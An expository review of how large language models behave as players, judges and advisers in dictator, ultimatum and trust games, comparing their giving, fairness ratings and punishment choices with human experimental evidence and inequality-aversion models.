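# Language models as players and as judges in dictator, ultimatum and trust games

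## The three games, how people play them and what people call fair

The dictator, ultimatum and trust games are short experiments with money that economists use to measure generosity, fairness and reciprocity. Each has two players, usually strangers who never learn each other's names. The rules are simple and the best move for a purely selfish player is easy to work out, so an experimenter can treat a different move as a sign of some other motive.

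Researchers now give the same games to large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model is a *player* when the prompt puts it in one of the roles and asks for that role's choice. It is a *judge* when it has no role in the game and is asked what would be fair or appropriate for a player to do. It is an *adviser* when a user in one of the roles asks it for a recommendation. An adviser may reasonably serve its user's interest, so its advice is weak evidence of what it would call fair.

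The *share* is the fraction of the pot that goes to the other party, from 0 to 1, and can be compared across these positions. The *player-judge gap* is the share a model gives as player minus the share it calls fair as judge. A positive gap means the model gives more than it calls fair for others to give. In people, the gap is negative.

### The rules and the selfish move

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, has 10 dollars and decides how much to give to a recipient, who has no say. A dictator who gives 3 dollars keeps 7, so the share given is 0.3. A selfish dictator gives nothing. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) describes the game as a pure measure of prosociality, because the recipient cannot retaliate for a poor split.

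The ultimatum game adds a veto. A proposer offers part of the 10 dollars to a responder, who accepts or rejects. If the proposer offers 3 dollars and the responder accepts, they take home 7 and 3. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. The selfish prediction assumes that both players care only about money. The responder then accepts any positive offer, because rejecting it would leave her with nothing. The proposer foresees this and offers the smallest unit available, which in whole dollars means offering 1 and keeping 9. Henrich (2000) gives the same prediction for a 20-dollar pot, where the proposer offers 1 and keeps 19.

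In the trust game, which Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe introduced in 1995, the total to be shared can grow. A sender holds 10 dollars and passes any part of it to a receiver. The experimenter triples the amount passed, and the receiver then returns as much or as little as she likes. If the sender passes 5 dollars, the receiver gets 15. If she then returns 6, the sender ends up with 11 dollars and the receiver with 9. A selfish receiver would keep all 15. A selfish sender foresees that and passes nothing, so the pair ends up with 10 dollars between them when they could have had 30. *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025) points out that this prediction also holds when the game is repeated for a finite number of rounds.

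*Cultures of Kindness*, an early version of Johnson and Mislin's meta-analysis, measures trust in a trust game as the fraction of the endowment that the sender passes, and trustworthiness as the fraction of the multiplied money that the receiver returns. In the example, these are 0.5 and 0.4. When the money is tripled, a receiver who returns one third of it gives back only what the sender passed, so the sender breaks even at a trustworthiness of 0.33.

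The trust game also lacks an obvious equal split. The return that equalises payoffs depends on whether the receiver starts with money of her own. Berg and colleagues gave both players 10 dollars, while many later experimenters gave money only to the sender. Suppose the sender passes 5 dollars, which is tripled to 15. If the receiver started with nothing, returning 5 dollars, a third of the tripled money, leaves both players with 10. If she started with 10 dollars, she has to return 10, or two thirds, to leave both with 15. A question about the "fair" return therefore can't be answered unless it specifies the endowments.

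### What people do

In *Dictator games*, Engel (2011) pooled experiments from 131 papers and found that people playing the dictator give away about 28% of the pot on average.

That average covers many different set-ups, and giving varies between them. Double-blind procedures, which keep even the experimenter from learning who gave what, cut giving by about half. In 1999, Bohnet and Frey let dictators identify the recipient and let recipients provide some information about themselves. Mean giving rose to 52%, and about 40% of the dictators gave more than half. Zhang and Ortmann re-analysed Engel's meta-study in 2014 and found it robust with one important exception. They found that dictators give less if they may also take money from the recipient, whereas Engel had reported no significant effect. So 28% is a reasonable first yardstick for the dictator game, but a model that gives 40% under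 one wording is not obviously more generous than people would be under that wording.

People offer more in ultimatum games than in dictator games. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) collected 75 results from 37 papers covering 25 countries. Proposers offered 40.4% of the pot on average, and responders rejected 16.2% of offers. The most common offer is half the pot, according to the review of human evidence in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026).

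Responders often reject offers below 20% of the pot, according to the literature summary in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026). Some responders reject larger offers too. In the first ultimatum experiment, which Güth and colleagues ran in 1982, proposers offered 36.7% on average, and one responder turned down 1.20 German marks out of 4, an offer of 30%.

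Proposers in the ultimatum game offer more than dictators give. Part of the difference may reflect a preference for fairness, but a proposer also has to worry that the responder will reject the offer. Polachek and colleagues interpret the difference as evidence that proposers anticipate rejection and offer more to avoid it. The two games together are therefore more informative than either alone, since a player who gives the same share in both is either ignoring the risk of rejection or would have given that much anyway.

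Offers and acceptance in the ultimatum game also vary with location and method. Oosterbeek and colleagues cite an average offer of 26% of a 160-dollar pot among 21 participants in Peru, and 51% of a 50-dollar pot among 11 participants in Japan. Some experimenters use the *strategy method*, in which, before seeing an offer, the responder states which ones she would accept. Proposers offer more under this method, and responders are less willing to accept.

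Larger pots slightly lower the share offered. Going from the smallest pot in the meta-analysis to the largest (17.6% of a country's yearly income per head) lowers the offer by less than 6 percentage points. Andersen and colleagues (2011) tested the effect of stakes directly in Northeast India, with 916 participants and pots from 20 to 20,000 rupees (roughly 0.41 to 410 US dollars). As the pot grew, proposers offered a smaller share and responders became less likely to reject low offers.

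The meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues left out experiments with hypothetical money, so its 40% figure comes from people who played for real money. This matters when comparing the figure with a language model's offers, because a model that types "I offer 4 dollars" has nothing comparable at stake.

The standard source for the trust game is *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011), a meta-analysis of 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. *The determinants of trust*, citing this meta-analysis, reports that senders passed 50% of their endowment on average, and slightly more in North America (52%) and Europe (54%). Receivers returned 37.2% of the multiplied amount, with a standard deviation of 11.4 percentage points, according to *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026).

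On those averages, a sender gains slightly by trusting. If she passes 5 of her 10 dollars, she gets back 37.2% of 15 dollars, or 5.58, and finishes with 10.58. (This is rough, since some of the replications doubled the money instead of tripling it.) She is risking 5 dollars for an expected gain of 58 cents, so expected profit alone seems an unlikely explanation for her behaviour.

Averages also hide the differences between individuals. Both the ultimatum and the trust meta-analysis treat each experiment's mean as a single data point, so neither shows this spread. *The determinants of trust* reports it for large representative samples from Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the United Kingdom and the United States. Senders passed 6 of 10 units on average, but very few people behaved like the average. 40% passed exactly half, 28% passed everything and 5% passed nothing. Receivers returned 34%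 of what was available. A model that sends 6 units every time would match the human mean but resemble hardly any human sample.

### What people call appropriate

When experimenters ask people directly what they regard as the right thing to do, respondents have no reason to think hard and some reason to give an answer that makes them look good. To address this, Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber proposed a method in 2013 in which respondents guess how other people will answer.

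Niszczota and Antoniou ran a recent version with a representative British sample in September 2025, and their procedure shows the steps:

- The rater reads a description of a dictator game with 10 pounds and sees all 11 possible whole-pound splits, from giving nothing to giving everything.
- She rates each split on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". The experimenters code the four answers as −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1.
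- The experimenters draw one of her ratings at random. If it matches the most common rating that others in the same condition gave to that split, she earns 50 pence on top of a flat fee of 75 pence.

The payment rewards raters for reporting the shared view, so a rater who privately thinks that dictators may keep everything still does best by ticking the answer she expects most others to tick. The ratings therefore measure the social norm as people perceive it, which can differ from what each of them personally believes.

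The 576 people who judged a human dictator gave the equal split the highest average rating, as did a parallel group who judged a language model dividing money on someone's behalf. When the experimenters resampled their participants 10,000 times, the gap between the two groups' top-rated splits stayed at zero. Individual raters agreed less, with only about 40% singling out 5 pounds as the most appropriate gift.

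People rate a share of 0.5 as most appropriate but give about 0.28 on average, a player-judge gap of −0.22. The givers come from decades of experiments in many countries and the raters from one British sample, so the gap compares two populations and does not show that any one person falls short of her own standard. It also compares a mean with a top-rated option. Still, the direction of the gap is hard to doubt, because dictators would have to give nearly twice as much to close it.

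Niszczota and Antoniou cite Krupka and Weber's finding that people's choices change when the norm changes, while their willingness to comply with it stays stable. The norm also depends on circumstances. For example, dictators who had to work for the money may see the recipient as less deserving of half. In the ultimatum game, most people can say what a decent offer is, but earlier research found no clear norm for how the responder should react to a bad one.

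### Writing the motives down

The best-known formal account of such behaviour is *inequality aversion*, a preference under which unequal payoffs lower a player's utility whichever side is ahead. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the standard version in 1999. For a player $i$ with payoff $x_i$, facing a player $j$ with payoff $x_j$:

$$U_i = x_i - \alpha_i \max(x_j - x_i,\, 0) - \beta_i \max(x_i - x_j,\, 0)$$

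The parameter $\alpha_i$ measures how much the player dislikes being behind, and $\beta_i$ measures how much the player dislikes being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume $\beta_i \le \alpha_i$ and $0 \le \beta_i < 1$, so players dislike being behind at least as much as being ahead, and none would throw away a dollar just to reduce a lead. When both parameters are zero, the formula describes the selfish player.

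Suppose a dictator has 10 dollars. Each dollar she gives away leaves her with one less and the recipient with one more, so her lead shrinks by 2 dollars. The smaller lead is worth $2\beta$ to her, so giving is worthwhile when $2\beta > 1$, or when $\beta$ is above one half.

| Gift | Dictator keeps | Lead | Utility if β = 0.4 | Utility if β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
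| 3 | 7 | 4 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The dictator with $\beta = 0.4$ does best by keeping everything, and the one with $\beta = 0.6$ does best by splitting equally. With $\beta = 0.5$, she is indifferent between all gifts up to 5 dollars. No permitted values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ lead a dictator to give more than half, because she would then lose money and also end up with less than the recipient. A player who gives more than half must therefore have some other motive.

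The same formula also explains rejected offers. A responder who accepts $s$ dollars out of 10, with $s$ below 5, gets a utility of $s - \alpha(10 - 2s)$, while rejecting gives her zero. She accepts when $s \ge 10\alpha/(1 + 2\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 1/3$ her threshold is 2 dollars, the 20% line from the experiments. With $\alpha = 1$ it rises to 3.33 dollars. A proposer who expects such responders makes a decent offer even if his own $\beta$ is zero.

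An obvious weakness is that real dictators often give 2 or 3 dollars, which the linear formula allows only at the knife edge of $\beta = 0.5$. A different kind of model handles this better. Niszczota and Antoniou use a simplified utility function from Fehr and Schurtenberger (2018) in which the player pays a psychological cost for falling short of a norm $c^*$. If she gives $c$ dollars, less than the norm requires, her utility is:

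$$u_i = x_i - \gamma_i (c - c^*)^2$$

Here $\gamma_i$ is her sensitivity to the norm. The penalty is zero if she gives at least the norm. Because the shortfall is squared, the penalty starts small and rises quickly as her gift falls further below the norm. If the norm is 5 dollars out of 10, her best gift is $5 - 1/(2\gamma)$, or zero if that is negative. A dictator with $\gamma = 0.25$ gives 3 dollars, and anyone with $\gamma$ at or below 0.1 gives nothing. So a person can fully accept that half is the fair norm and still give 30%.

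The two formulas suggest different quantities to look for in a language model. In the inequality aversion model, a player cares about the payoffs themselves, while in the norm model she cares about a rule, so a change in the perceived rule should change her play even if every payoff stays the same.

### What kind of thing a chat model is

A language model begins as a *base model*, trained on a huge body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A base model continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant, partly by training it on human ratings of its answers. Araujo and Uhlig describe the aim of post-training as aligning the model's outputs with human standards of helpfulness and safety. Post-training also gives the assistant an accommodating manner, a *helpful register*, which might produce generous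 play that doesn't reflect any view about fairness.

A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that comes before the conversation, such as "You are a helpful assistant." When Araujo and Uhlig had models propose splits, their system prompt only set the format of the reply: a rationale, an amount to keep and an amount to distribute, with the two amounts adding up to the pot. A *persona* is a character or trait that the prompt tells the model to adopt, such as an age and gender, or "greedy". *Default play* is what a model does with no persona and a minimal or empty system prompt.

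Models usually pick each token with some controlled randomness, so the same prompt can produce different offers on different runs. Experimenters therefore repeat each prompt. Araujo and Uhlig ran each combination of model, amount and player types 50 times, and Polachek and colleagues queried each model 150 times per condition. Because those 150 answers come from one model, they give a good estimate of how it responds to that prompt, but they are not a sample of 150 different players.

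## Asking a model what is fair

To work out a player-judge gap, an experimenter needs the model's verdict as well as its play. Different methods of getting a verdict measure different things. The table applies six methods to the same 100-dollar pot.

| Method | Sample question | What the answer measures |
|---|---|---|
| Rate a given split | "A had 100 dollars and gave B, a stranger, 30. How appropriate was that, from very inappropriate to very appropriate?" | Approval of one split. Repeating it for every split shows which one the model rates highest and how fast approval falls away from it. |
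| Name the fairest split | "A has 100 dollars to divide with B. What is the fairest division?" | The model's ideal, provided it can work the division out |
| Choose from a menu | "Which is fairest for A and B: 100 and 0, 70 and 30, 50 and 50, or 30 and 70?" | Preference among options that the experimenter picked |
| Advise a player | "I have 100 dollars and can give any part of it to a stranger. How much should I give?" | A recommendation, which may serve the user |
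| Predict behaviour | "1,000 people each have 100 dollars and can give any part to a stranger. How many give nothing, how many give 10 dollars, and so on?" | An estimate of what people do |
| Pay to punish | "A kept 80 of 100 dollars and gave B 20. You have 30 dollars. For 10 of them you can wipe out A's earnings. Do you?" | Disapproval, weighed against a cost |

The table includes advice and predictions, which aren't strictly verdicts, because a loosely worded prompt can easily produce either. For example, "What should a player give?" might get a moral answer or a strategic one.

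### One pot, three answers

In a dictator game with 100 dollars, the natural answer to "What is fair?" is to give 50 dollars, and the British raters in Niszczota and Antoniou's experiment agreed. "What do people do?" is a factual question, and Engel's average implies that they give about 28 dollars. The answer to "What should I do?" depends on what the user wants. If she wants to keep as much money as possible, she should give nothing.

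The set of answers is different in the ultimatum game. Half is still the obvious fair offer, and the average human offer is about 40 dollars. But an adviser that believes this responder will accept anything from 30 dollars up should tell a proposer who only cares about money to offer 30. A model can give all three answers without contradicting itself, because they are answers to different questions.

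Confusing these questions can badly distort the gap. Suppose a model gives 50 dollars as dictator but answers "nothing" when a user asks "How much should I give?". An experimenter who scores that answer as a verdict on fairness gets a gap of +0.5, which makes the model look far more generous than its own standard requires. But the model might answer that half is fair if asked directly, in which case the true gap is zero.

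A model's predictions can also be wrong. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024), in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, collected the instructions from 108 dictator game experiments in 12 countries. They gave each set to GPT-4 and asked how 1,000 people in the experiment's country would choose. In the 94 standard games, people gave 30.6% on average, while GPT-4 forecast 42.4%. Its forecast was too high in 74 of these games.

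A forecast of 42% lies between what people do and what they call fair, so it is tempting to conclude that GPT-4 mixed up the two questions. The full distributions, which were available for 41 of the experiments, don't really support that:

| Gift | Actual share of dictators | GPT-4's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.7% | 22.3% |
| Half | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Everything | 8.5% | 21.6% |

GPT-4 forecast too few equal splits and far too many people who give everything away. If it had substituted the fair answer for the factual one, it should have forecast too many equal splits. The scoring may have slightly flattened the forecast peak at half, because the experimenters spread any range that GPT-4 gave evenly over the steps it covered. GPT-4 also overestimated generosity in games where dictators could take money from the recipient. It forecast a mean gift of 0.176, but the real mean was −0.167,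 so people took more than they gave.

The error persisted when Capraro and colleagues kept only papers that had appeared online before 2021, which GPT-4 could have seen in training. They suggest that it may come from an optimistic slant in the training text or from the later training on human feedback, but say they can't tell which. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the 12-point error is weak evidence about current models. It still shows that a model can roughly match the distribution of human behaviour, with peaks at nothing, half and everything, yet get the average substantially wrong.

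### Naming a fair division and picking one from a list

Asking a model for the fairest split seems the most direct method. The question is easy when people are dividing cash, since a dollar is worth the same to everyone. It is harder when they are dividing objects that they value differently, because several reasonable ideas of fairness then lead to different divisions.

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested models on such problems, most of which came from a 2007 questionnaire study by Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe. One problem has three people, three items and 5 units of money. The table gives each item's value to each person.

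| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Ben | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Cem | 50 | 5 | 45 |

Suppose Ann gets item 1, Ben item 2 and Cem item 3 (the names are added here for readability). They value these items at 45, 40 and 45, so giving the 5 units of money to Ben brings everyone to 45. This division is *equitable*, meaning that everyone is equally well off by their own valuation. But Cem would rather have Ann's item, which is worth 50 to him. If Cem gets the money instead, the totals become 45, 40 and 50, and nobody would prefer anyone else's bundle. That makes the division *envy-free*, though less equal.

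Among people, 55.1% proposed the equitable division and 12.7% proposed the envy-free one. GPT-4o proposed the equitable division in 8% of its answers and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B never proposed it. Hosseini and Khanna ran every problem 100 times per model, so these low rates aren't due to a few odd samples.

They then offered the models a menu of four or five divisions, usually the ones people had proposed most often. GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal division in more than 60% of answers on each of the five problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked it in more than 70% on all but one. The contrast with the divisions the models produced themselves was greatest on a problem where the equal division is neither envy-free nor efficient. GPT-4o produced that division once in 100 tries and Claude never did, but both chose it from the menu more than 80% of the time.

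One explanation is that GPT-4o and Claude favour equality but can't find the equal division on their own. The models' written explanations support this. The models tended to give each item in turn to whoever valued it most. This shortcut often produces an efficient or envy-free division but rarely an equal one. They also made obvious errors, such as comparing two values wrongly. Showing them a worked example raised the number of equal answers on some problems but not all.

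Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, though, because Gemini and Llama chose the equal division from the same menus in less than 2% and less than 1% of answers, respectively. Gemini usually picked the division with the largest total value, even though that left people with very different payoffs. So these two models seem to apply a different standard of fairness, at least with this form of prompt.

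Dividing 100 dollars in half takes no search, so if the difficulty of searching explains the results for GPT-4o and Claude, the split they name and the split they pick from a menu should agree when the pot is cash. Hosseini and Khanna didn't test cash alone, but they did test money alongside items. When everyone valued the items identically, all the models except GPT-4o divided the money equally, even though the items had left some people better off and the money could have made up the difference. A model that answers "50 and 50" in a dictator game may therefore be halving the cash by default, without comparing what the players end up with.

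### Rating a share

A model that rates someone else's division does not have to find one itself. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, gave models questions that 150 people had answered in an earlier study. In each question, the respondent is one of four pirates dividing ten items of treasure. In a typical prompt, the whole treasure is worth 236 dollars to the respondent, who receives a trophy and a jacket together worth 73 dollars and must say whether this share is acceptable. The share is *proportional*, meaning that it is worth at least a quarter of the total, here 59 dollars, to the person who gets it.

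Each model answered ten questions as each of 150 stand-ins, one per human participant. The respondent is judging its own share, so it isn't quite a judge as defined earlier. Han and colleagues list judgements by an impartial observer as future work.

Most of the models were stricter than people. When respondents saw only their own bundle, people accepted 80% of shares that were proportional or met one of two looser standards. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest model in the study, accepted 33%. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as strict, and Google's small Gemma 3 accepted 4%. A 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was close to people, accepting 77%.

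The models' answers matched those of their human counterparts between 55% and 67% of the time. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, matched best, and the advanced reasoning models did worse. Agreement was highest for very small and very large bundles, where people also agree with each other.

The wording of the question changed the answers a great deal. Some respondents said whether their share was acceptable. Others could keep it or swap with another pirate, and the experimenters counted keeping it as judging it fair. People approved of 73% of shares when asked if they were acceptable and 31% when offered a swap. Phi-4's approval rate fell similarly, from 63% to 26%, while GPT-5.6 Terra's barely changed (30% to 26%) and DeepSeek-R1's rose from 25% to 46%. Replacing "acceptable" with "fair" also lowered approval across models, which makes sense, since people accept many things they wouldn't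 call fair.

The models' written reasoning suggests why the two wordings differ. Another model sorted three models' reasoning by the standard used, and a second sorter largely agreed. When the respondent saw only its own bundle, it checked whether its share reached a quarter of the total in 75% to 100% of cases. When the prompt offered a swap, the respondent reasoned from its own payoff in 65% to 97% of cases, except where the division was already envy-free. Written reasoning may not reveal how a model reached its answer, but here it fits the change in the answers. Offering a swap seems a poor way to ask a model what is fair, because it leads the model to answer as a player rather than as a judge.

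The swaps also gave respondents a chance to be generous. In one version, respondents could see what each bundle was worth to the others. A substantial fraction of people accepted swaps that helped another pirate at their own expense, while most models never did. When a swap would benefit both sides, every model accepted it more than 80% of the time, compared with less than half for people. This is some evidence against models being generous in every setting, although choosing among bundles of treasure is very different from playing a dictator game.

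### Judging the person who gives

A model can also judge the giver instead of the split. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, wrote 43,200 short scenes in which one person helps another or refuses to. The giver loses something by helping, but the recipient gains more than the giver loses. They told 21 models whether the person in need had a good or a bad reputation, and asked each to label the giver "good" or "bad".

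When the person in need had a good reputation, the models nearly all agreed that helping was good and refusing was bad. Only Llama 2 7B, an old and small model, stood clearly apart. When the person had a bad reputation, the agreement broke down. Researchers who study reputation have names for four possible rules, all of which treat people of good reputation in the same way:

| Rule | Helping a person of bad reputation | Refusing a person of bad reputation | Simulated cooperation |
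|---|---|---|---|
| Image score | good | bad | 0.51 |
| Simple standing | good | good | 0.75 |
| Shunning | bad | bad | 0.24 |
| Stern judging | bad | good | 0.96 |

Most models mixed image score and simple standing, so they approved of helping anyone and varied in how harshly they judged a refusal. Newer and larger versions tended to move toward simple standing. Llama 3.3 70B was the only model close to stern judging.

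The last column gives the fraction of encounters in which one agent helps another, in a simulation where all 100 agents adopt the rule. The simulation assumes that the recipient of help gains five times what the helper gives up, and that everyone shares the same opinion of everyone else. When agents instead hold private opinions that can differ, cooperation under Llama 3.3's rule falls to nearly zero, while rules close to image score hold up better.

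Dictators and recipients in the standard money games are strangers without reputations, so the broad agreement about helping people in good standing is probably the more relevant result. But it can't be used to determine what share is fair, because a model with only two labels might call both a 10-dollar gift and a 90-dollar gift good.

The labels also depend on details unrelated to fairness. Pires and colleagues found that the judgments of nearly all the models varied somewhat with the gender and cultural background suggested by the names, and varied more with the kind of help the person needed. When the experimenters told models that the goal was to maximise cooperation, the models they tested moved toward image score, a rule that punishes every refusal. Another rule produced more cooperation in the main simulation.

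### Paying to punish

People can call a division unfair without giving anything up, so some experiments make the judge pay to act on that view. In a *third-party punishment* game, an observer sees one player divide money with another and can spend some of her own to punish the divider. Observers who punish gain nothing from it, so economists treat the payment as a sign that they care about the fairness norm.

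*Outraged AI* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,068 model agents with 1,159 adults, across 796,100 decisions in total. The agents were made by giving persona prompts to only four models (GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1), so the sample is much less varied than its size suggests.

A trial went like this:

- The observer sees how a divider has split 30 points with a receiver, for example 18 to 12.
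- She reports how pleasant or unpleasant her feelings are, and how intense, each as a number from −100 to 100.
- She has 10 points of her own. She can accept the split and keep them, or pay a stated price between 0 and 9 points to reduce the divider's earnings to zero.
- She reports her feelings again.

All four models punished more often than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times the human odds for o3-mini, 35 times for GPT-3.5 and 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. The difference in how often they punished is large, but smaller than these ratios make it look. If people punished half the time, for example, 12 times the odds would mean punishing 92% of the time.

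People punished more as the split became more unequal, and less as punishment became more expensive. The models' punishment jumped between 15:15 and 16:14, then stayed high however unequal the split became. On a 100-dollar pot, that would mean punishing someone for keeping 53 dollars. The models also responded less to the price than people did. GPT-3.5 even punished more as the price rose, which looks more like a failure to handle the trade-off than a view about fairness. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, took more account of the price.

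In a second study, Wu and colleagues left out the questions about feelings for some participants, and found that people and models punished more when they had to report their feelings. The effect was larger in GPT-3.5 and both DeepSeek models than in people, and about the same in o3-mini. A model doesn't need to have feelings for this to happen, since one that has just written down a strongly negative number may simply give a verdict consistent with it. When someone asks a model for a verdict, an earlier question in the same conversation can change the answer.

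A smaller experiment found less uniform results. In *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same game with five models and 54 people. DeepSeek-V3 again punished the most and largely ignored the price, but Qwen 2.5 7B rarely punished anyone. The human average was close to that of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which is hard to reconcile with the 35-fold odds for GPT-3.5 in the larger study. The smaller study's human average is less certain than the larger study's because it comes from only 54 people. The papers also share some researchers, so they aren't fully independent.

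A deeper problem with using punishment to measure a model's verdict is that the model loses nothing by punishing. Punishment is informative in people because they pay for it with real money. A model's choice about whether to "pay" 9 points is just another answer to a question, and a more complicated question than "was that fair?" A low punishment rate is also ambiguous, because the model might judge the split fair, or judge it unfair but consider the price too high.

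### Rating every split, and what people expect of models

In the rating task from Krupka and Weber's *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, people earn money for guessing how others will rate each split. These ratings help to predict how much people give. Giving models the same task would provide the closest match to the human evidence on norms, and it would be useful to know whether a model's ratings predict its own play. A search found no studies that give language models this task, though one may exist.

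To run the task with a model, the experimenter would have to decide whose ratings it must match. If it must match human raters, the task becomes a prediction about people, and Capraro's results give reason to doubt such predictions. If it must match other runs of the same model, the task measures how well the model predicts its own answers. The payment also has no obvious counterpart for a model. It would probably be simpler to drop the guessing and ask the model to rate all 11 splits directly, since the experimenter wants the judge's own opinion.

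Niszczota and Antoniou used the task to ask people about models, in two experiments with 2,658 participants. In the dictator game, the 1,153 British raters rated the equal split highest whether a person made the decision or delegated it to a language model. However, nearly twice as many people gave their highest rating to handing over all 10 pounds when a model divided the money as when a person did.

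That doubling should be read cautiously, because the average rating for giving everything was only slightly higher for models, and the difference could easily be chance. The more reliable result is that people rated models lower for every gift from nothing up to 7 pounds, by between 0.10 and 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1. Even the equal split was rated 0.20 lower, so part of what people disliked was probably the delegation itself. But they marked models down more for splits that favoured the dictator than for those that favoured the recipient.

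In the other experiment, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it would be to reject ultimatum offers. They thought it no worse for a model to reject an offer on someone's behalf than for a person to do so. When a model had made the offer, they rated rejecting a low offer as no more appropriate than usual, but rated rejecting an offer of more than half as more appropriate, by 0.12 to 0.17 on the same scale. Niszczota and Antoniou interpret this as concern for the person whose money the model is giving away. By that standard, a model that offers a stranger 70 of its user's 100 dollars has made a mistake, even though the offer would look generous in a table of average offers.

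## Dictator games: what models give when nobody can refuse

The dictator game is the simplest test of a model as a player, because the model gains nothing within the game by giving money away. The result can still depend on how the experimenter words the prompt and collects the answer.

### Running a trial

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, ran their dictator game like this:

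- The system prompt is "You are a helpful assistant."
- A first message proposes a game. A second explains that the model has 100 dollars to divide with another player, who simply receives whatever the model decides.
- The second message gives an example in which the model keeps 60 dollars and gives 40. It then asks for one concrete amount, marked with double square brackets.
- A program reads the marked number. The experimenters discard the answer if the model refuses, ignores the format or names an amount outside the range.
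- They repeat the trial until they have 100 valid answers.

The *temperature* setting controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At zero, the model gives nearly the same reply every time. Wang and colleagues reviewed 12 published experiments on models and found temperatures ranging from 0 to 1. The variation may not matter much, since neither their tests nor earlier ones found significant differences in behaviour across temperatures.

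Repeating one prompt 100 times shows how much a model's answers vary on that prompt, but not whether they would change with the wording. Suppose a model gives away half the money under nine wordings of the game and all of it under another. An experimenter who uses only that last wording gets 100 identical answers and wrongly concludes that the model always gives everything away. Testing several paraphrases protects against this mistake, as long as none of them hints at an answer.

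The experimenter also has to turn each reply into a number. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) told models to reply with only an integer, which makes the reply easy to read but leaves no room for an explanation. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) let each model answer freely, then asked it to convert its reply into a fixed format recording how much it kept, how much it gave and whether it had refused. This preserves the reasoning, but a model can misread its own reply, and no second model checked the conversion.

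Refusals can also distort the result. If a model declines to play in 40 of 100 trials and splits equally in the other 60, dropping the refusals makes it look perfectly consistent. Only four of the 12 experiments that Wang and colleagues reviewed reported how many answers were invalid.

### What an average hides

Suppose one model gives 50 dollars out of 100 every time, while another gives nothing in half of its answers and all 100 dollars in the other half. Both give 50 dollars on average, so if both rate an equal split as fair, both have an average player-judge gap of zero. Yet every answer from the second model is 50 dollars away from the split it rated as fair.

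The human average hides two peaks as well. In the experiments that Capraro and colleagues collected, the most common gifts were nothing and half.

Each human dictator usually decides once, so two peaks in the results suggest two kinds of people. A model's answers all come from one system, so two peaks could instead mean that the model randomly gives one answer or the other to the same prompt, or that some wordings reliably produce one answer and other wordings the other. An experimenter has to compare the results for each wording to find out which.

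If the middle half of a model's answers are all exactly 50%, an ordinary box plot collapses to a line and may mark up to half of the data as outliers. To avoid this, Einwiller and colleagues used letter-value plots, which show more of the distribution, and marked only the most extreme 10% of answers as outliers.

### Eight models and ten wordings

Einwiller and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3 Haiku, Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. They wrote ten neutral versions of the dictator prompt by hand and ran each ten times, which gave up to 100 answers per model in each condition. They used no personas, whereas Ma had varied personas in an earlier dictator study.

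In the standard condition, the model had 10 dollars and the system prompt was "You are a helpful assistant." The experimenters then varied the system prompt, the amount and the unit one at a time, using eight versions of each. Some amounts had 10 or 20 decimal places. The units included several currencies, litres of water and kilograms of rice.

Most of the models' offers centred on an equal split, whatever the system prompt, amount or unit. When the models didn't give half, they usually gave more. Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of the pot. Qwen favoured itself more often than the other models did.

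The generous departures are hard to reconcile with inequality aversion, which never leads a dictator to give more than half. A model that gives away 8 of its 10 dollars must be following another rule or no stable rule.

The effect of the system prompt depended on which one the experimenters used:

| System prompt | Effect on giving |
|---|---|
| Empty, or short ones such as "You are a helpful assistant." | Little change, except in Mixtral |
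| DeepSeek's commercial prompt | Marked rise in DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT and Llama |
| Grok's commercial prompt | Large rise in Gemini, GPT and Llama |
| Claude's commercial prompt | No significant change |

The first row suggests that an empty prompt and a one-line prompt are nearly interchangeable for measuring default play in most of these models, and that the word "helpful" in the system prompt isn't what makes them generous. They may still be generous because of a habit of helpfulness from post-training, which would remain when the system prompt is empty.

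The commercial prompts are long sets of instructions written for chat products. Length alone can't explain their effect, since Claude's prompt had no effect. But a model may well give more inside a product than in an experiment without such a prompt.

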